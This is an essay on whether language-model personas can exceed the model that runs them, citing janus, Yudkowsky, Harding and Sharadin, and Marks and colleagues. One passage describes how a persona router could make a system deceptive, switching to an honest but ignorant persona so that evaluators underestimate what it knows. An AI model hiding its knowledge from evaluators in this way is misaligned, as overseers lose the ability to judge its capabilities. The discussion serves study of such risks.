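| The stored weights | The comparison has no clear meaning, because weights compute nothing until a program runs them |
| A single pass | Yes, by writing down results for later passes to use |
| The sampling loop | No, because the loop produces all the character's words |
| The deployed system with its tools | Normally no, because the character works inside it (the system can exceed the loop alone) |

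The loop does better from some starting texts than from others. Write C(x) for the chance that it solves a given problem when it starts from text x. A prompt that introduces a mathematician is one choice of x, so

C(mathematician) ≤ max C(x),

where the maximum runs over all the starting texts that the comparison allows. The mathematician may well beat the default assistant, just as the French translator beat OpenAI's own prompt in the GPT-3 experiments. But then one starting text has beaten another, and the loop is the same. The comparison has to exclude texts that contain the answer, since the loop could simply copy it.

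An account of what a model can do also has to consider how likely an output is, not just whether it is possible. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so hardly anyone would say that it can answer questions.

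Tools let a system exceed the loop by supplying calculations and observations that the loop did not produce, and a user can do the same. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *What's it like to be a chat?* that a user and one or more language models simulate a character together, so the character's mind belongs to the conversation and not to any one network. If the user points out that the character dropped a minus sign, and the character then gets the right answer, the user deserves part of the credit. A test of what the loop can do alone must therefore exclude such hints.

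### The two bounds

janus's limit on characters, "the model's power", is correct if it means what the loop can do from the best starting text. It is then true almost by definition, because each character is one of the things the loop can do. janus put the limit in a parenthesis, and was mainly arguing that a model's skill at prediction does not fix the goals or the skill of the characters it writes. If "power" means the power of a single pass, the limit is false.

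Dearnaley's limit is false as he stated it, because he specified a single pass. The odd-or-even problem disproves it for networks that store numbers with a fixed number of bits.

Each token is still limited to what the network can compute in one pass. This hardly matters for a calculation that splits into small steps, but it matters more when progress depends on seeing at once which of a thousand lemmas is worth trying. The character can make up for poor judgement by trying many lemmas, provided that it or a checker can recognise success.

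*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* also describes a limit that comes from the training data rather than the number of passes. A base model learns to continue text that people wrote. Dearnaley argued that even an enormous base model would not play a character with an IQ of 1,000, because nobody with that IQ has ever written anything. He acknowledged that IQ has little meaning so far outside the range of the tests. He guessed that further training and prompting might stretch a model to about 240, and that going beyond this would require characters of that level to write an internet's worth of new text for the next model to learn from. He later added that progress could be much quicker where a program can check the results, so vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before comparable AI scientists. AI systems' results in mathematics during 2026 fit that view well.

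janus was more optimistic about ordinary training text. The best writer in the data does not set the limit, on this view, because a network learns regularities that run through all the texts and can combine them in ways that no writer did. As an example, janus cited Decision Transformer, a system that learned from records of random behaviour and still matched the best methods of its kind. A character may therefore exceed everyone whose writing the network learned from, without exceeding the loop.

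### Knowledge in the weights and in the text

janus's comparison with physics credits the student, and not the laws of physics, with knowing the course. A deflationary view of characters assigns the credit the other way round. The trained model has the ability and uses it at inference time, and the character is only a way of prompting it. Both views predict the same text from the same weights, prompt and random draws. They differ over what deserves the credit for it.

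For a short prompt, the deflationary view is more convincing. The laws of physics contain no French, so a student who speaks French must have learned it and stored it in her brain. A language model's weights do contain French. Suppose a prompt introduces a French translator in ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. The prompt can carry at most

10 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 166 bits,

about as much as 21 characters in a plain text file. No dictionary fits into that, so the translator's French has to come from the weights. janus saw the difficulty, and warned in the same essay that rules and configurations play different roles in physics and in language models.

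The text matters more as a run goes on. One of the Fermat agents could reuse a proof from two days earlier, but a fresh copy of the same weights without the project's files would have had to find it again. Since the weights are identical, the notes are also what make this agent different from any other copy. janus's way of assigning credit therefore fits a long run much better than a one-line prompt.

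### Predicting a text and writing it

A network may also be more capable than the characters it plays. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can demand more than producing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write the entry "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A network given only 8,633 has to find 89 to predict what comes next, which takes 24 divisions if it tries the primes in order. If the primes have several hundred digits, a person can still multiply them easily, but the network has no practical way to find them from their product.

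Training also rewards the network for predicting which mistakes a particular writer will make. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can reproduce his errors, although she would not make them herself. He also pointed out that people spend hours on some texts, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in perhaps 200 steps.

Commenters disputed his conclusion that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Predicting the next word almost perfectly is certainly harder than predicting one's surroundings well enough to live as a typical person, but this compares a near-perfect standard with an ordinary one, and people would also find it hard to do their own tasks perfectly. Others thought the argument needed only the weaker claim that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a network reaches human level.

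Human ability does not limit how well a network can predict text, but rewarding an ability does not guarantee that a network acquires it. A network that cannot factor large numbers will keep predicting their factors badly. Only tests of a particular network can show whether it has surpassed human ability.

A critic of janus's essay used Yudkowsky's argument to question whether language models simulate at all. Someone who posts a scrambled code followed by the original text had the text first and computed the code from it. A network cannot recover the text by imitating that process, because it does not start with the text. The critic thought that a network mostly just solves the problem on many kinds of hard questions. Defenders replied that janus's claim was about the growing text, which the network extends by a learned rule, regardless of what happens inside its layers.

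If the critic is right about the layers, much of a character's skill may come from circuits that all of the model's characters share. For example, a pirate and an accountant could use the same circuits for addition.

Writing notes first can remove the extra difficulty of prediction. A character asked for an entry in the list of primes can pick 89 and 97 in its notes, multiply them, and then write the entry in the required order, working forwards as the person did. So the same network can both exceed a character and fall short of it. Its weights may hold the right answer to a question that an error-prone character gets wrong, but it may need that character to write out forty lines of working for a calculation too long for one pass.

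A character's wrong answer may come from its role or from a limit of the network. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. With a language model, we can investigate by asking another character the same question. If a chemist character on the same weights answers 100°C, the network had the fact, and the first character was wrong because of its role. If every character fails, the limit is probably in the network. Marks and colleagues think such a limit is why assistants have miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

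### From shoggoth to operating system

If a network can do more than its characters, something other than a character might be using the extra ability. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from. One end of this range is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that has become a popular image for a language model behind a friendly mask.

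| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What this would mean for ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoggoth | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends | The hidden agent could be more capable than the character |
| Actor | Another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | The actor could know things that the Assistant appears not to know |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to play | The personas could be far more capable than the router |
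| Operating system | A simulation engine with no goals | Only characters pursue goals, with abilities that the engine supplies |

Characters come closest to exceeding the model under the router view. Marks and colleagues suggest imagining that the personas are superintelligences and that the router only matches patterns. Each persona would then be far more capable than the router that selects it, but it would still not exceed the network, because the same weights compute both the router and the personas.

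They also describe how a router could make a system deceptive even if none of its characters is. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob would be honest when he said he didn't know the results, although the weights contain them. Anyone who judged the system by questioning Bob would underestimate what it knows.

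Outside chats, models trained as assistants mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues count this against a strong shoggoth view, since a hidden agent with its own goals might be expected to pursue them outside chats too.

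But Marks and colleagues found exceptions. In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that if a coin lands heads they will ask a harmless question about dice, and if it lands tails they will ask for help poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 such messages, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Either the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or those preferences leak into the other characters it writes, or the network now expects stories to turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

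A network can have goals without having a persona. Networks have learned superhuman chess and Go with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training after the base stage would give such goals more room to develop. These goals would make an assistant harder to understand through its character, but they would not change what the loop can compute.

### Taking the character away

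An experiment could measure what a character contributes by keeping the weights, tools, number of samples and number of tokens the same, and changing only whether a character does the talking. For the list of swaps, it could compare three conditions. In the first, a chatty mathematician called Ada states the new order after each swap. In the second, the model writes only the five letters after each swap, with neutral padding to make the text equally long. In the third, Ada talks just as much about the puzzle but never states the order.

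Ada should do about as well as the bare letters, and much better than when she leaves out the order, because later passes need only the order.

Results on other tasks with checkable answers are similar. When five copies of a model voted on answers to school mathematics problems, giving the copies professions did not improve the results. A small reasoning model improved on three of four tests when researchers stopped it from writing words such as "I", "we" and "hmm". But neither experiment removed the character completely. Copies without professions still answer as the default assistant, and reasoning without an "I" still reads like a person's reasoning. Removing a character would probably change advice more, since expert roles bring out details that a plain prompt does not.

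A fair test also requires equal effort on both prompts. If researchers try fifty descriptions of Ada and one neutral instruction, Ada may do better only because they tried more prompts for her. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that researchers comparing two models should test each under the conditions that suit it best, even if the prompts then differ.

If Ada still won, by 60% to 50%, her introduction would be a better way to start the loop on such problems. Her ability still would not exceed the loop's, because running from her introduction is one of the things the loop can do. A tie would be evidence against characters as a source of ability, but not against written steps, since both conditions include them.

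### Paper, rooms and gliders

People can often work out more by writing things down than by thinking in their heads. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that such aids can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook that he always carries. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga recalls it from memory. They held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because he relies on the notebook as she relies on her memory.

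A language model depends on its text even more than Otto, in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, depends on his notebook. Otto remembers that he has a notebook and why he opened it, but an ordinary network has only the text to carry it from one token to the next. A character is therefore more like Otto with his notebook than Otto alone, and unsurprisingly it can do more than the network can in a single pass. The notebook helps Otto find the museum, and the text helps the character solve problems, even if critics of Clark and Chalmers are right that relying on a tool does not make it part of one's mind.

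Another comparison is John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to the virtual-mind reply, running the rulebook may create a mind distinct from both the person and the room. The philosopher David Cole supported this reply by imagining a room that answers in both Chinese and Korean. If the two sets of answers show different memories and wishes, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language, it seems wrong to attribute both to one mind.

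Alice and Bob could be two such speakers. If the virtual-mind reply is right, a character might understand something that the program running the network does not, but the character still cannot answer better than the rulebook allows. Searle assumed from the start that the room's Chinese was perfect, so he and his critics disagreed about who understands, not about what the room can do.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people using a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that a companion who lasts through the conversation is an illusion, because data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each handle one step of it. He compares this to a clinic where the patient sees a different doctor at each visit, and each doctor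 has read the notes. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model, unlike two doctors, have exactly the same dispositions.

Keeling and Street consider characters real because attributing beliefs and wishes to them is the only practical way to predict a conversation. They compare a character to a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a shape of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, although gliders are not part of the rule. People have also built patterns that can carry out any computation. These patterns can do far more than one application of the rule could, but everything they do results from applying it repeatedly. Likewise, a character can do more than the network can in a single pass, but everything it does results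 from running the network in a loop.

### Trying and succeeding

Harding and Sharadin treat a language model as the function that its weights and architecture compute, which turns text into scores for the next token. They count the sampling method, the prompt and the scaffold as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

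A model "tries" to add, in the sense used here, if addition is the best explanation of its output. This does not require a will. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies with 57, which is also the sum. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding should answer 58, while one that is following the order will still answer 57. Rewording the question without changing the numbers should not affect the answer of a model that is adding. The same test also detects prompts that give the answer away.

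The definition separates two ways in which a prompt can raise a score. With invented numbers for 100 questions:

| Prompt | Attempts at the task | Right answers | Right when attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| With worked examples | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| With written reasoning | 60 | 54 | 90% |

Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples mainly get a model to attempt the right task, while written reasoning makes its attempts more successful. Like the worked examples, the French translator probably helped mainly by making the task clear. A character can also do both. For example, a sceptic may lead the model to write out checks it would otherwise skip, and those checks can correct its answer.

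On this definition, a model has every ability that one of its characters reliably shows, including abilities that require pages of written steps. Yet Harding and Sharadin use "the model" to mean the same function that a single pass computes. So two people can agree on what the model is and still disagree about whether a character exceeds it, if one considers what the function does in one run and the other considers what it can do when a loop runs it thousands of times.

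Harding and Sharadin make an exception for complex scaffolds that link many calls together. They would treat such a scaffold as a change to the architecture that creates a new model. They regard this as largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting whatever stays fixed in every test as part of the model. By that standard, the Fermat agents and their shared map of statements could count as a new model, and it would be unsurprising if they outperformed Claude working alone.

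A deployed system can also do less than the model inside it. Suppose a perfect filter stops every recipe for a dangerous chemical from reaching the user. The system cannot provide the recipe, but the model keeps the ability, and a character inside the system can still write a recipe that no user will see.
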